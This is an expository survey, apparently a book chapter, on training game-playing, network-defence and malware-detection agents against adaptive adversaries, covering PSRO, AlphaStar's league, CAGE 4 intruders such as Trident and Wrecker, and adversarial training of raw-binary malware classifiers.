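A cooperative policy can fail badly with a partner trained to lower its score. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a policy for a cooperative game that scored 240 when paired with itself and 4.6 with such a partner. The training method prevents the partner from simply sabotaging the game. The partner instead exploited the policy's reliance on the two agents always moving around each other clockwise.

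### Building a population one best response at a time

To reduce this dependence, Lanctot and colleagues proposed *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. The method keeps a growing list of policies for each player and a table of how they score against each other. It works as follows:

1. Each player's list starts with a single policy that acts at random.
2. The algorithm assigns a probability to every policy in each list. These probabilities are the player's mixture.
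3. Each player trains a new policy by ordinary reinforcement learning against frozen opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
4. The new policies join the lists, and simulated games fill in the missing entries of the table.
5. The algorithm computes new mixtures from the table and returns to step 3.

Several older methods differ only in how they choose the mixture. Repeated best response puts all the weight on the newest opponent and can cycle, as the inspector did. *Fictitious play* weights all past opponents equally. *Double oracle* uses the equilibrium of the table, the pair of mixtures from which neither player gains by switching to another listed policy.

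Double oracle finishes quickly in the inspection game. Suppose the lists start with "check A" and "attack A". The attacker's best response to an inspector who always checks A is to attack B, so "attack B" joins the attacker's list. The attacker now always attacks B, so the inspector adds "check B". The table then covers the whole game, and at its equilibrium the inspector plays the safe mixture, checking A 75% of the time.

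Larger games can take much longer. In rock-paper-scissors, the lists must contain all three moves before the mixture is safe, and in the worst case double oracle has to list every policy. An agent trained against an equilibrium mixture also gets no practice in situations that the mixture never produces, so Lanctot and colleagues gave every listed policy a minimum probability.

They tested a parallel version of PSRO with a fixed number of levels, each training against the levels below. With ten levels, the loss in laser tag fell from 34.2% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the largest. (For the middle map, they report a fall from 62.5% to 8.2%, but their averages give 61% and 13%.) Most of the improvement came from the first few levels. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five, close to the 15.0% with ten.

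These tests used unfamiliar partners rather than attackers. Lanctot and colleagues also computed exploitability in a small poker game. Their population-trained agents won more against a set of fixed programs than agents trained by a neural version of fictitious play, but ended up more exploitable.

### Robots beaten by an opponent lying on the ground

An agent trained against past versions of its opponents can still be easy to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. The robots competed at running past a blocker, taking or saving penalty kicks, and sumo wrestling. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's policy and trained a new adversary against it for less than 3% as many steps as the victim had trained.

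In the running game, a normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper didn't stand up either. A sumo wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so in the sumo game the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against the other two victims the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

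Gleave and colleagues ran two controls that help explain the results. In the first, they hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary, although it did worse against a normal blocker, so the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. In the second, they tested opponents that moved at random or not at all, which were just as unfamiliar to the victim but had not trained against it. These opponents won less than 1% of games in running and sumo, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the adversary's success there. In the penalty game they won between 30% and 50%, so unfamiliarity may well explain much of the adversary's success in that game.

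Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against its adversary, whose win rate fell to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. Training against both worked better, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. When the researchers trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up.

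This result resembles a single round of the Go experiment, though Gleave and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging. The new adversaries had to make physical contact, which suggests that retraining had closed off attacks that work by confusing the runner. But they also beat the original runner, so it had always been vulnerable to tripping, and neither self-play nor the first adversary had revealed that. The researchers suggested continually adding new agents to the training pool.

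### One adversary or several

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) varied the number of adversaries. Their simulated robots (a one-legged hopper, a "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant") learned to move while an adversary added its own commands to the robot's, at up to a quarter of the robot's maximum strength.

A robot learning to walk east in the wind illustrates the case for training against several adversaries. If its only adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to push back against a north wind and may become unstable when the wind stops. An adversary that chooses a new random direction at every moment is little better, because the gusts cancel out. With several adversaries, one can blow steadily from the north and another from the south, so the robot has to learn to walk in both winds.

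At the start of each practice episode, the program picks one adversary at random from the population, and all the adversaries keep learning. They differ only because of their random starting points and the randomness of training. The total amount of practice is fixed, so each adversary gets less of it in a larger population.

Vinitsky and colleagues first swapped adversaries between training runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, while robots trained with three adversaries generally held up. This test is much like the one for joint policy correlation and has the same limitation. The swapped adversaries had learned to beat other robots, so the test doesn't show how well a new adversary would do if trained against the finished robot.

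The robots were then tested in conditions absent from training, in which different parts of their bodies had unusually high or low friction. The table gives average rewards on these tests. The last column is for robots trained without an adversary, but with randomly varied friction and mass.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Varied friction and mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
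| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against several adversaries clearly helped the hopper and modestly helped the half-cheetah. For the ant, one adversary worked about as well as five. Varying the conditions directly worked best for two of the robots but badly for the half-cheetah, which learned to do well at low friction but did worse in all other conditions.

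The hopper's scores rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then tended to decline as it grew towards eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the adversaries in larger populations were undertrained, but they did not establish this. They also say they have no compelling theory of why training against several adversaries helps.

### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against the best-known population of opponents. Each player in the game chooses one of three races, gathers resources and builds an army while seeing only part of the map. Many strategies form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained networks to imitate human players from recorded games. The networks then entered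 a *league*, where twelve agents kept learning for 44 days and regularly added frozen copies of themselves, bringing the league to almost 900 players.

The three *main agents*, one for each race, were the ones the team wanted to make strong. According to Vinyals and colleagues, these agents played 35% of their games against the current main agents, 50% against all past players, and 15% against past exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat. Past players that were harder to beat came up more often. If an agent beats opponent B with probability *x*, its chance of being matched with B is proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where a larger *p* concentrates the games more on the hardest opponents. With *p* = 1, an opponent the agent beats half the time comes up five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time, and an opponent it always beats never comes up.

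Three *main exploiters* trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. They played against the current versions, but an exploiter that was still losing heavily also played against earlier ones. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter started over from a model trained to imitate humans. Six *league exploiters* trained against the whole league to find strategies that no player in it could beat. After saving a copy, each had a 25% chance of starting over.

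An exploiter didn't have to be a good all-round player. Vinyals and colleagues analysed part of the league and found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only around 200 that involved main agents alone.

To find out what each role added, they ran smaller leagues with one map and one race. The table shows the main agents' Elo rating, which estimates strength from game results. It also shows the whole league's *relative population performance*, the expected result when two leagues play each other, each using its equilibrium mixture of players.

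| League | Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both types of exploiter made the main agents stronger and the league much harder to beat. The ratings may slightly favour the full league, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from an earlier full league. Relative population performance covers only opponents already in the other league, so it can miss a weakness that no agent in either league has found.

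A separate comparison, without exploiters, shows why the main agents played both current and past opponents. An agent trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1,519, but its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged only 46%. Training evenly against past versions raised that win rate to 69% but lowered the rating to 1,143. Splitting training equally between self-play and difficult past opponents gave a rating of 1,540 and a win rate of 71%.

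On the public game server, the finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players. It played under anonymous accounts, with only 30 games per race in the final test. Vinyals and colleagues point out that this test does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist opponents who played it repeatedly. Its most famous result was therefore achieved against skilled humans who had little opportunity to adapt to it.

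AlphaStar's league may have missed weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters given particular goals were far better than AlphaStar-style exploiters at finding flaws in both the main agent and the league.

### How much of this self-play can do alone

Researchers built many of these methods because they believed ordinary self-play fails in games with hidden information. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested that belief in 7,000 training runs. Their five games, which included liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves, were small enough for a computer to find the exact best response to a policy. Neither PSRO nor neural fictitious play did better than well-tuned self-play, and PSRO was mostly not competitive.

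The self-play methods that did well reward the agent for keeping its choices random and limit how far its policy can change in one update. The inspection game shows why rewarding randomness helps, even without a list of past opponents. Suppose each side also receives half the *entropy* (a standard measure of randomness) of its mix. At the new equilibrium, the inspector checks A about 79% of the time. An adaptive attacker can then raise the loss to 0.79, so the inspector's exploitability is only 0.04, compared with 0.25 for always checking A.

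Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the original version of PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, and stopped every run at 10 million steps, when all the methods still seemed to be improving. Four of the five games were also rather similar. Even so, a later paper, *EMAgnet* (2026), which proposes a new self-play method, treats self-play with a strong reward for randomness as the baseline to beat.

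Two other papers support the view that self-play can produce strong agents. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, agents that trained against their current selves did slightly better than agents that trained against saved past versions, scoring 43.5% compared with 40.6% in the hardest of three comparisons. The paper notes that past opponents might help more in longer training. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that led the public rankings of an online strategy game for two months without having trained against a population. Human players therefore had more time to look for a weakness than AlphaStar's opponents had. Neither result comes from a test against an attacker trained specifically to beat the agent.

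Fighting games allow a direct comparison between scripted and learning opponents. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark based on games such as Street Fighter, where agents can train against the computer's built-in characters or against each other. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes tests in which new adversaries trained against frozen agents from this benchmark. The agent trained in single-player mode was more exploitable than almost all those that had gone on to two-player training, including with PSRO and an AlphaStar-style league. But when two agents had simply learned at the same time, new adversaries still beat them in 96% of games on one side of the screen and 91% on the other. Li and colleagues conclude that it remains difficult to train an unexploitable agent without human knowledge.

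### When more opponents don't help

Adding opponents is useful only if they behave differently. *PopGen* (2026) measured the number and diversity of training partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The diversity score rose from 0 with one partner to 0.51 with four, then levelled off because the first few partners already covered most of what a player can do in the game. Adding the fourth partner improved the agent's results with new partners by 34%.

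*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compares populations of eight by how differently their members act in the same situations on average, and also by how different the two most similar members are, because an average can hide near-duplicates. Both papers study cooperative partners, so they show how to measure variety but not how much variety is needed to stop an attacker.

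In competitive games, too, training against varied opponents tends to help agents against unfamiliar ones, though they sometimes do slightly worse against an opponent they know. *MAGE* (2026) trained language-model agents to play tic-tac-toe. Agents trained against one fixed opponent did slightly better against it than agents trained against several, but they adapted more slowly to a stronger version that neither group had faced. In *StarCraft+*, training against a mixture of frozen models improved results against the built-in bots in most scenarios. It gave slightly worse results in one scenario where training against the bots themselves already produced a 100% win rate.

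An agent may not learn to defend against an attack even if its training population includes opponents who use it. Suppose the inspector trains against ten fixed attackers, three of whom attack A and seven B. Attacks on A still make up more than a quarter of the total, so the inspector's best response is to check A every time and do nothing about the attack on B, despite having met it thousands of times. For training to produce a safe policy, the proportions of attacks have to change in response to the inspector, as they do when the league favours difficult opponents or when the adversaries keep learning.

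Other populations lack the opponent that matters because their members cannot learn to behave like it. Vinitsky's adversaries could push a robot's joints but couldn't change its weight, and AlphaStar's exploiters always started from the same policy, trained to imitate human play. A limited training budget has a similar effect. *DiffFP* (2025), which trains agents by a form of fictitious play, notes that stopping the training of each best response early fills a population with undertrained policies.

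Some games also have too many situations for any population to cover. In competitive Pokémon, each player brings a team of six creatures, and Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VGC-Bench* that about 10^139 teams are possible. They trained agents by self-play, fictitious play and double oracle. Agents trained and tested with a single team beat a professional player. As the number of teams grew, even the method that had done best with one team struggled.

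## Network-defence agents trained against scripted intruders

A network-defence agent watches an organisation's computers for intruders and acts on its own to drive them out. Most of these agents have learned against one or two scripted intruders, whereas AlphaStar practised against a league of almost 900 players. They learn in simulators, because nobody can train an agent on live break-ins to a working network. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in real use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. The evidence for these agents therefore comes almost entirely from simulations and depends on the intruders in them.

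### The simulated networks

Much of the research uses the CAGE challenges, public competitions built on the open-source simulator CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that each challenge supplies "red" intruders written for its own scenario, and entrants build a "blue" agent to protect the network from them. A "green" agent imitates ordinary users and sets off false alarms.

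*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in computer security, describes the network in the second challenge, CAGE 2, as 13 computers in three zones. The intruder tries to reach a critical server in one of the zones. The defender can examine a machine, remove a malicious program, set up a decoy, or wipe the machine and restore it from a clean copy. This last action, Restore, carries a penalty because it puts the machine out of use for a while. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the defender also loses points for whatever access the intruder has gained to each machine. Scores are never positive, and zero means a perfect defence.

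CAGE 2 has two active intruders. B-line starts with full information about the network and heads straight for the critical server. Meander tries to take over every machine on its way there. The defender can delay or block either one, but neither changes its strategy in response, so both are fixed adversaries.

In the larger CAGE 4, five blue agents jointly defend a network modelled on a military one, and the number of machines varies between episodes. The default intruder starts in a contractor's network that nobody defends. It tracks its progress on each machine it finds, from knowing that the machine exists to controlling it fully, and draws its next action from a fixed table of probabilities for that stage. The defenders lose points when simulated users can't work or reach a service, and when the intruder disrupts an important system. A team that does nothing for a full 500-step episode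 scores −6,593 against this intruder.

A separate simulator, CyberWheel, bases its intruder's actions on techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Its defender earns points when the intruder falls for a decoy, so a good score there is a large positive number.

### From one script to another

McFadden and colleagues measured how well a defender's skill carries over between the two CAGE 2 scripts. They trained defenders against B-line, Meander or a mixture of the two, and tested each against all three. The table gives average scores.

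| Trained against | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The B-line defender scores 85.1 points lower against Meander than against B-line, although neither intruder adapts. Meander is the harder opponent, which accounts for 42.0 points of that gap: even the defender trained against Meander scores only −61.0 against it, 42.0 points below the B-line defender's score against B-line. The other 43.1 points arise because the B-line defender never trained against Meander.

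In the opposite direction, the transfer gap understates how much performance is lost by training against a different opponent. The defender trained on Meander does only 18.0 points worse against B-line than against Meander, but it does 60.0 points worse against B-line than a defender trained on B-line. The first difference is smaller because B-line is an easier opponent than Meander, and the Meander defender failed to benefit from that.

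McFadden and colleagues conclude that mixed training reduces the problem. It clearly helps compared with training on the wrong script. Against Meander, the mixture defender beats the B-line defender by 24.9 points, and against B-line it beats the Meander defender by 38.8. But it scores about 20 points below each specialist on that specialist's own script. When tested on the mixture, it beats the B-line defender by only 1.2 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Because it trained against both scripts, its results don't show how it would do against a third.

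The order of moves can matter nearly as much as the choice of intruder. In the original simulator, the defender moves before the intruder in each turn. A defender trained this way scored −17.2 in the original order, but −72.7 when McFadden and colleagues let the intruder move first. A defender trained with the intruder moving first scored −15.8 in that order, so nearly all of the loss was avoidable. A poor result against a new intruder may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to unfamiliar conditions.

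McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security from 2018 to 2025. They judged that 23 (34.9%) did nothing effective about conditions that change over time, and that another 13 dealt with only some of the changes. The papers most often failed to account for changes in other parties' behaviour, for example by assuming that an attacker was fixed. However, only seven of the papers were about autonomous network defence, and the review excluded systems with several learning agents, so the 34.9% figure is weak evidence about CAGE 4 defenders.

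### Designs that cope better with unfamiliar scripts

Part of the brittleness comes from how a defender represents the network. Many defenders receive a fixed list of facts, with each machine always in the same place on the list. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, report that such a defender performs worse when the machines are reordered in an otherwise identical scenario. They represent the network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines, and train a single defender across many layouts and several intruders. They report that it learns to generalise across layouts.

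*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) takes a similar approach. Its neural network computes a description of each machine from the features of that machine and its neighbours, then uses the same learned rule to rate the possible actions on every machine. Adding a machine adds actions to rate but doesn't require retraining. King and colleagues report that their agents did better than all earlier ones when the computer network changed or new intruders appeared.

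Rice and colleagues tested their CAGE 4 defender, KEEP, against eight scripts that vary the stock intruder, for example by concentrating on one part of the network or by avoiding machines where earlier attempts had failed. KEEP scored −187 against the stock intruder and between −99 and −206 against the variants. It did better against seven of the variants than against the stock intruder, and slightly worse against the eighth. KEEP is therefore robust by the usual test, performance against unfamiliar scripts, but all eight variants inherit most of their behaviour from the stock intruder.

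### An intruder that learns

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, August 2026) ran a much harder test, training a separate intruder against each of five frozen defenders, four in CAGE 4 and one in CyberWheel.

Trident uses three language models. The first summarises the log of an earlier attack on the defender. The second, a planner with 7 billion parameters, reads the summary and proposes a strategy for a whole episode. The third turns the strategy into a program, which runs against the defender in the simulator.

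Only the planner learns. It proposes eight strategies for each log, and each strategy earns points for progress, such as gaining control of a machine, and loses points for failed or invalid actions. If strategy *i* earns a reward r_i, its *advantage* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards).

Training makes strategies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The CAGE 4 results come from planners that had made 2,400 trial attacks, each one episode long, whereas Masukawa and colleagues trained their copy of KEEP for 500,000 episodes. These figures cover only practice in the simulator and leave out the planner's earlier training as a language model.

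The planner adapts only between attacks. During an episode, its program can react to what it finds on the network but does not change. In CAGE 4, it also replaces only parts of the stock intruder, mainly the rules for choosing a machine and an action.

The table compares Trident with the default script, the same planner before training, and an intruder trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to choose one action at a time. Masukawa and colleagues attacked two versions of H-MARL, which splits the defence into sub-tasks. MARL is a simpler team of agents that each learn from what they see. Lower scores are worse for the defender.

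| Defender | Default script | Ordinary learning intruder | Untrained planner | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP (retrained copy) | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL, first version | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 |
| H-MARL, second version | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 |
| MARL | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 |
| CyberWheel defender | 4,575 | −66 | 2,108 | 36 |

In CAGE 4, Trident increased the four defenders' losses by 930%, 541%, 138% and 903%, an average of 628%. That average gives most weight to defenders that had lost little against the default script. Their combined losses rose from 1,447 to 6,892 points, an increase of 376%. By either calculation, these defenders' losses against the default script were a very poor guide to their losses against a different intruder.

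The CyberWheel defender lost more than 99% of its reward, but this figure is harder to interpret. The defender earns its reward from decoys, so an intruder that learned to avoid them would remove most of that reward even if it harmed no more real servers. Trident did learn to abandon suspicious machines after repeated failures. In an earlier version without a penalty for touching decoys, it had learned to attack them repeatedly, which raised both its own reward and the defender's.

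The ordinary learning intruder did much less damage than Trident in CAGE 4, even though it had more than three times as much practice in the simulator. It increased losses by an average of 36% across all four defenders, or 71% when the second version of H-MARL is excluded, because that defender did far better against it than against the default script. In CyberWheel, however, the ordinary intruder did slightly better than Trident.

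A tester who used only the ordinary intruder would have thought the CAGE 4 defenders fairly robust. Each learned attacker gives only a lower bound on how much a defender can lose, as with the poker players that Timbers and colleagues attacked. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) also found that which intruder does better depends on the simulator. In a CyberWheel network of 1,010 machines, intruders trained by reinforcement learning broke into machines but stalled before gaining full control. In CAGE 4, language-model intruders gained privileged access but rarely used it to disrupt anything.

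Comparing Trident with the untrained planner gives a rough idea of how much of the damage required learning. The planner caused 65% as much extra damage as Trident to the first version of H-MARL, but only 16% as much to KEEP. It is an imperfect control because it also reads a log of an attack on the defender and can reason about it. Masukawa and colleagues also excluded the planner's failed programs from its average but included Trident's, which favours the planner.

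Masukawa and colleagues did not report how a planner trained against one defender performs against another, which would show how closely the planner had fitted the defender it trained against. They also did not retrain any defender on Trident's attacks, so their results cannot show how much of the loss was avoidable.

### A hand-written script that does similar damage

Three months later, Rice and colleagues provided evidence on how much of the damage requires an adaptive intruder. They wrote Wrecker, a script that uses no learning, search or language model. It is a modified stock intruder that gains full control of machines faster, spends more of its time disrupting services, and often returns to machines it already controls.

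| Defender | Stock script | Wrecker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL, first version | −136 | −843 | −850 |

The Trident scores come from Masukawa and colleagues' tests, where the defaults were slightly different. Even so, Wrecker does about as much damage to H-MARL as an intruder trained specifically against it. In six runs of the same test, H-MARL averaged −883 against Wrecker, a little worse than its score against Trident. For KEEP, Wrecker adds 928 points to the loss, about half of the 1,881 that Trident adds.

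Wrecker appears to be harsher in general, rather than well fitted to one defender, since it multiplies the losses of two differently designed defenders by about six. Rice and colleagues also varied the script in steps. KEEP scored −317 against a faster intruder that still chose its targets at random. They then gave increasing weight to machines the intruder already controlled, and KEEP's score fell to −539 when these machines had 16% of the weight, −773 at 32%, and −1,116 at the 64% used in Wrecker. KEEP's good results against the eight milder scripts did not predict these losses.

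Wrecker is not entirely independent of Trident. Rice and colleagues specified it in the format Trident's planner uses, and one of the strategies Masukawa and colleagues published, like Wrecker, favours machines the intruder already controls. So learning may have helped reveal the weakness, but once someone knows of it, an intruder can exploit it without adapting to the defender.

The rest of KEEP's loss to Trident might come from Trident's adaptation to KEEP, or from a strategy that would hurt any defender. It might also partly reflect which copy of KEEP was used, because Masukawa and colleagues trained their own. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from three random starting points, the resulting defenders scored −190, −219 and −317 against the stock intruder. Running Trident's finished programs against the original KEEP and against H-MARL would help to separate these explanations.

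Rice and colleagues came closest to building a reference defender when they trained KEEP further against Wrecker. Three runs improved KEEP's average score by 26, 72 and 109 points, which is at most 12% of the loss that Wrecker had added. Against a version of Wrecker with half the weight on machines it already controlled, one run improved by 70 points and the other two got worse by 52 and 124.

More of the loss may have been avoidable than the small share these results suggest, because each run continued from a finished defender and KEEP's training program discards four-fifths of the episodes it generates. A defender trained against Wrecker from the start might do much better. Rice and colleagues also wrote a simple defender that can see exactly which machines the intruder has compromised and restores them. It scored −275 against Wrecker, so knowing which machines are compromised makes the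 script far less damaging. No real defender has that information, and nobody knows how close one could come by learning from alerts, many of which are false.

### What a CAGE 4 score includes

Comparisons like these also depend on how CAGE 4 calculates its scores. KEEP chooses each action at random, using probabilities it assigns to the options. The official evaluation script fixes the random numbers that set up the network but not the ones KEEP uses to choose actions, so a second run gives a different result. Rice and colleagues attribute 89% of the variation between KEEP's episodes against the stock intruder to these random choices. Two runs of the same KEEP agent on the same 100 networks differed by as much as 14.9 points against the stock intruder and 89.3 against Wrecker.

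Noise of this size can't explain a fall of several hundred points, but it does make H-MARL's scores of −843 and −850 effectively the same. The gap of 4.65 points between the first two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard is probably noise too. The small margins of error in *Trident* don't contradict this. The ±1.42 that Masukawa and colleagues give for KEEP on the default script, for example, measures the spread between three averages of 500 episodes each.

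A tester's choice of settings can lower a defender's score more than some attacks do. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its score against the stock intruder fell by 365 points, from −187 to −552. The ordinary learning intruder had lowered the score of Masukawa and colleagues' copy of KEEP by 109 points.

CAGE 4 also deducts one point for every Restore order, a penalty that has little to do with the intruder and isn't listed in the scoring tables in its instructions. KEEP issues about 77 Restore orders an episode and H-MARL issues 37, so the penalty makes up 41% of KEEP's loss against the stock intruder and 27% of H-MARL's. H-MARL scores 51 points better than KEEP, but 40 of those points come from issuing fewer Restore orders.

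Against Wrecker, both defenders issue about as many Restore orders as before, so the penalty for those orders falls to 7% of KEEP's total loss and 5% of H-MARL's. Excluding the penalty, KEEP's loss rises from 110 to 1,042 points, more than ninefold instead of sixfold. A percentage increase such as Trident's 628% therefore depends partly on how often each defender restores machines in normal conditions.

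The penalty for Restore can lower a defender's score even when nothing on the network has changed. A Restore takes five steps in CAGE 4, and the simulator ignores new orders to an agent that is still busy, but it still applies the penalty when the ignored order is a Restore. KEEP and H-MARL normally check whether an agent is free. With the check switched off, H-MARL lost 146 points, although its agents carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. KEEP lost 100 points, almost all of them from penalties for ignored orders. A researcher who rebuilt either defender without this check could easily mistake the lower score for a weakness.

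An intruder's orders are also ignored while it is busy. Rice and colleagues point out that this could hold back an attacker that learns to issue an order at every step. They have not measured the effect, and it is unclear whether it contributed to the ordinary learning intruder's weak results in CAGE 4.

Rice and colleagues examined five published sets of CAGE 4 results, including those in *Trident*. None gave all the details needed to compare its scores with another set's: the exact copy of the defender, how the researchers sampled and averaged its episodes, what they scored, and which intruder the defender faced. *Trident*'s main finding still holds because the falls in score are so large, but precise rankings of the defenders are unreliable.

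### Training defenders against learning intruders

McFadden and colleagues recommend training intruders and defenders in alternation, so that each side keeps meeting new behaviour. Masukawa and colleagues hope that others will use Trident in this way. Neither team reports testing a defender trained this way against a fresh adversary, and Rice and colleagues' audit doesn't include such a defender either. These studies therefore don't show whether training both sides together makes a network defender less exploitable.

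Double oracle would begin with the safest random choice among the defenders already trained, and the CAGE 2 scores show what this step might achieve. If an organisation used McFadden and colleagues' mixture defender with probability *r* in each episode, and their Meander defender otherwise, its expected loss would be 79.0 − 38.8*r* against B-line and 61.0 + 18.2*r* against Meander. At *r* of about 0.32, the expected loss is 66.7 against either script. The best single defender has a worst-case expected loss of 79.0, so choosing at random improves the worst case by about 12 points. Adding the B-line defender would not help, because it loses so heavily to Meander.

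This improvement is no larger than the uncertainty in some of the scores used to calculate it, and it applies only to B-line, Meander and mixtures of the two. The next step would be to train a new intruder against this random choice of defenders. If that intruder found a new way to do damage, as Wrecker did in CAGE 4, the figure of 66.7 would no longer hold.

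## Malware detectors trained against programs that disguise themselves

The intruders in CAGE 4 and CyberWheel exist only in simulators, but researchers can test malware detectors on real malicious programs. The attacker in these tests is also unusually restricted, because a disguised program must still work.

### What an attacker can change

Someone trying to fool an image classifier can nudge any pixel's value up or down. But changing one byte of a program without accounting for the others will probably break the file, so the attacker has to choose edits that preserve the program's behaviour. The number of edits is much less restricted, since the disguised file doesn't need to resemble the original.

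Defenders can list some of these edits in advance, which also shows them what an attacker leaves unchanged. A detector that relies on those unchanged parts is hard to fool. The list alone guarantees little, since KataGo lost even though the rules of Go specify every legal move.

Some detectors read a file's bytes without running it. Others run the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records the program's actions. Real antivirus products combine several such checks, so a program that evades one may not evade the others.

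### Three ways to disguise a file

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. They used three kinds of disguise. Rewriting swaps instructions for equivalent ones, displacement moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect, and appending adds bytes to the end of the file. In each case the attacker has full access to the detector and favours edits that make the file look less malicious to it.

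The detectors trained on weakened attacks. For rewriting and displacement, the attacker made one to ten passes over each file in training, but up to 200 in the tests. After training each detector, Lucas and colleagues computed new test attacks against it, using 100 malicious programs that were not in its training data. The test attackers were therefore adaptive, but limited to one known kind of disguise.

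The table shows the share of disguised programs that got past each detector after a full round of training. The last column gives the share of ordinary malware each detector caught when set to flag 0.1% of harmless programs. The rows for rewriting and displacement are averages across several detectors.

| Trained on | Rewriting | Displacement | Appending | Ordinary malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
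| No attacks | 26% | 90% | 84% | 96% |
| Rewriting | 10% | 81% | 83% | 95% |
| Displacement | 15% | 14% | 65% | 95% |
| Appending | 16% | 66% | 30% | 90% |
| All three | 13% | 14% | 21% | 91% |

Every detector improved most against the attack it had trained on, but improved unevenly against the other attacks. Training on displacement helped against rewriting almost as much as training on rewriting did. Training on rewriting helped little against displacement, which still succeeded 81% of the time. Lucas and colleagues suggest that displacement and appending have something in common, since both insert runs of bytes chosen to mislead the detector.

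The researchers also tested disguises that were not in the detector's training, using a mixture of edits from another team's attack program, such as renaming or adding sections of a file. The detector trained on all three attacks classified 49% of these files correctly, compared with 23% for the original detector.

The original detector provides a rough control for the strength of this new attack. It missed 77% of the newly disguised files, a smaller share than with displacement or appending. The trained detector did far worse against the new mixture than against either of those attacks, probably in large part because the mixture was unfamiliar. Some of the misses may be harmless, however, because five of the seven new edits occasionally broke the program.

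Training detectors against weak attacks worked surprisingly well, which matters because strong attacks are slow to run. A rewriting attack originally took 4,424 seconds on average, and Lucas and colleagues calculated that a full round of training would take 31 years if the attacks ran one after another. A round took one to ten days with fewer passes, faster code and more than 140 parallel workers.

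Training on random edits protected the detector less than training on edits chosen to fool it. Training on random displacement reduced the success rate of real displacement attacks from 90% to 78%, while training on edits chosen to fool the detector reduced it to 13%. Training on random rewriting gave no protection. Choosing edits to fool the detector took at most a fifth longer than using random ones.

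More aggressive training could also make a detector worse. When Lucas and colleagues trained one on larger amounts of appended data, its detection rate for ordinary malware fell from 96% to 17%, and appending attacks succeeded 94% of the time.

### A learning agent that edits behaviour reports

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) worked with a detector used in a commercial antivirus product. The detector reads a sandbox report of what a program did, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and the system functions it looked up. Their method, AutoRobust, trains an attacker to edit these reports.

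The attacker may add entries of any type and replace any entry except system functions, because replacing those could break the program. It may not remove entries, which would generally require rewriting the program's source code. When the attacker changes a file name, the software changes it throughout the report, as a real renaming would.

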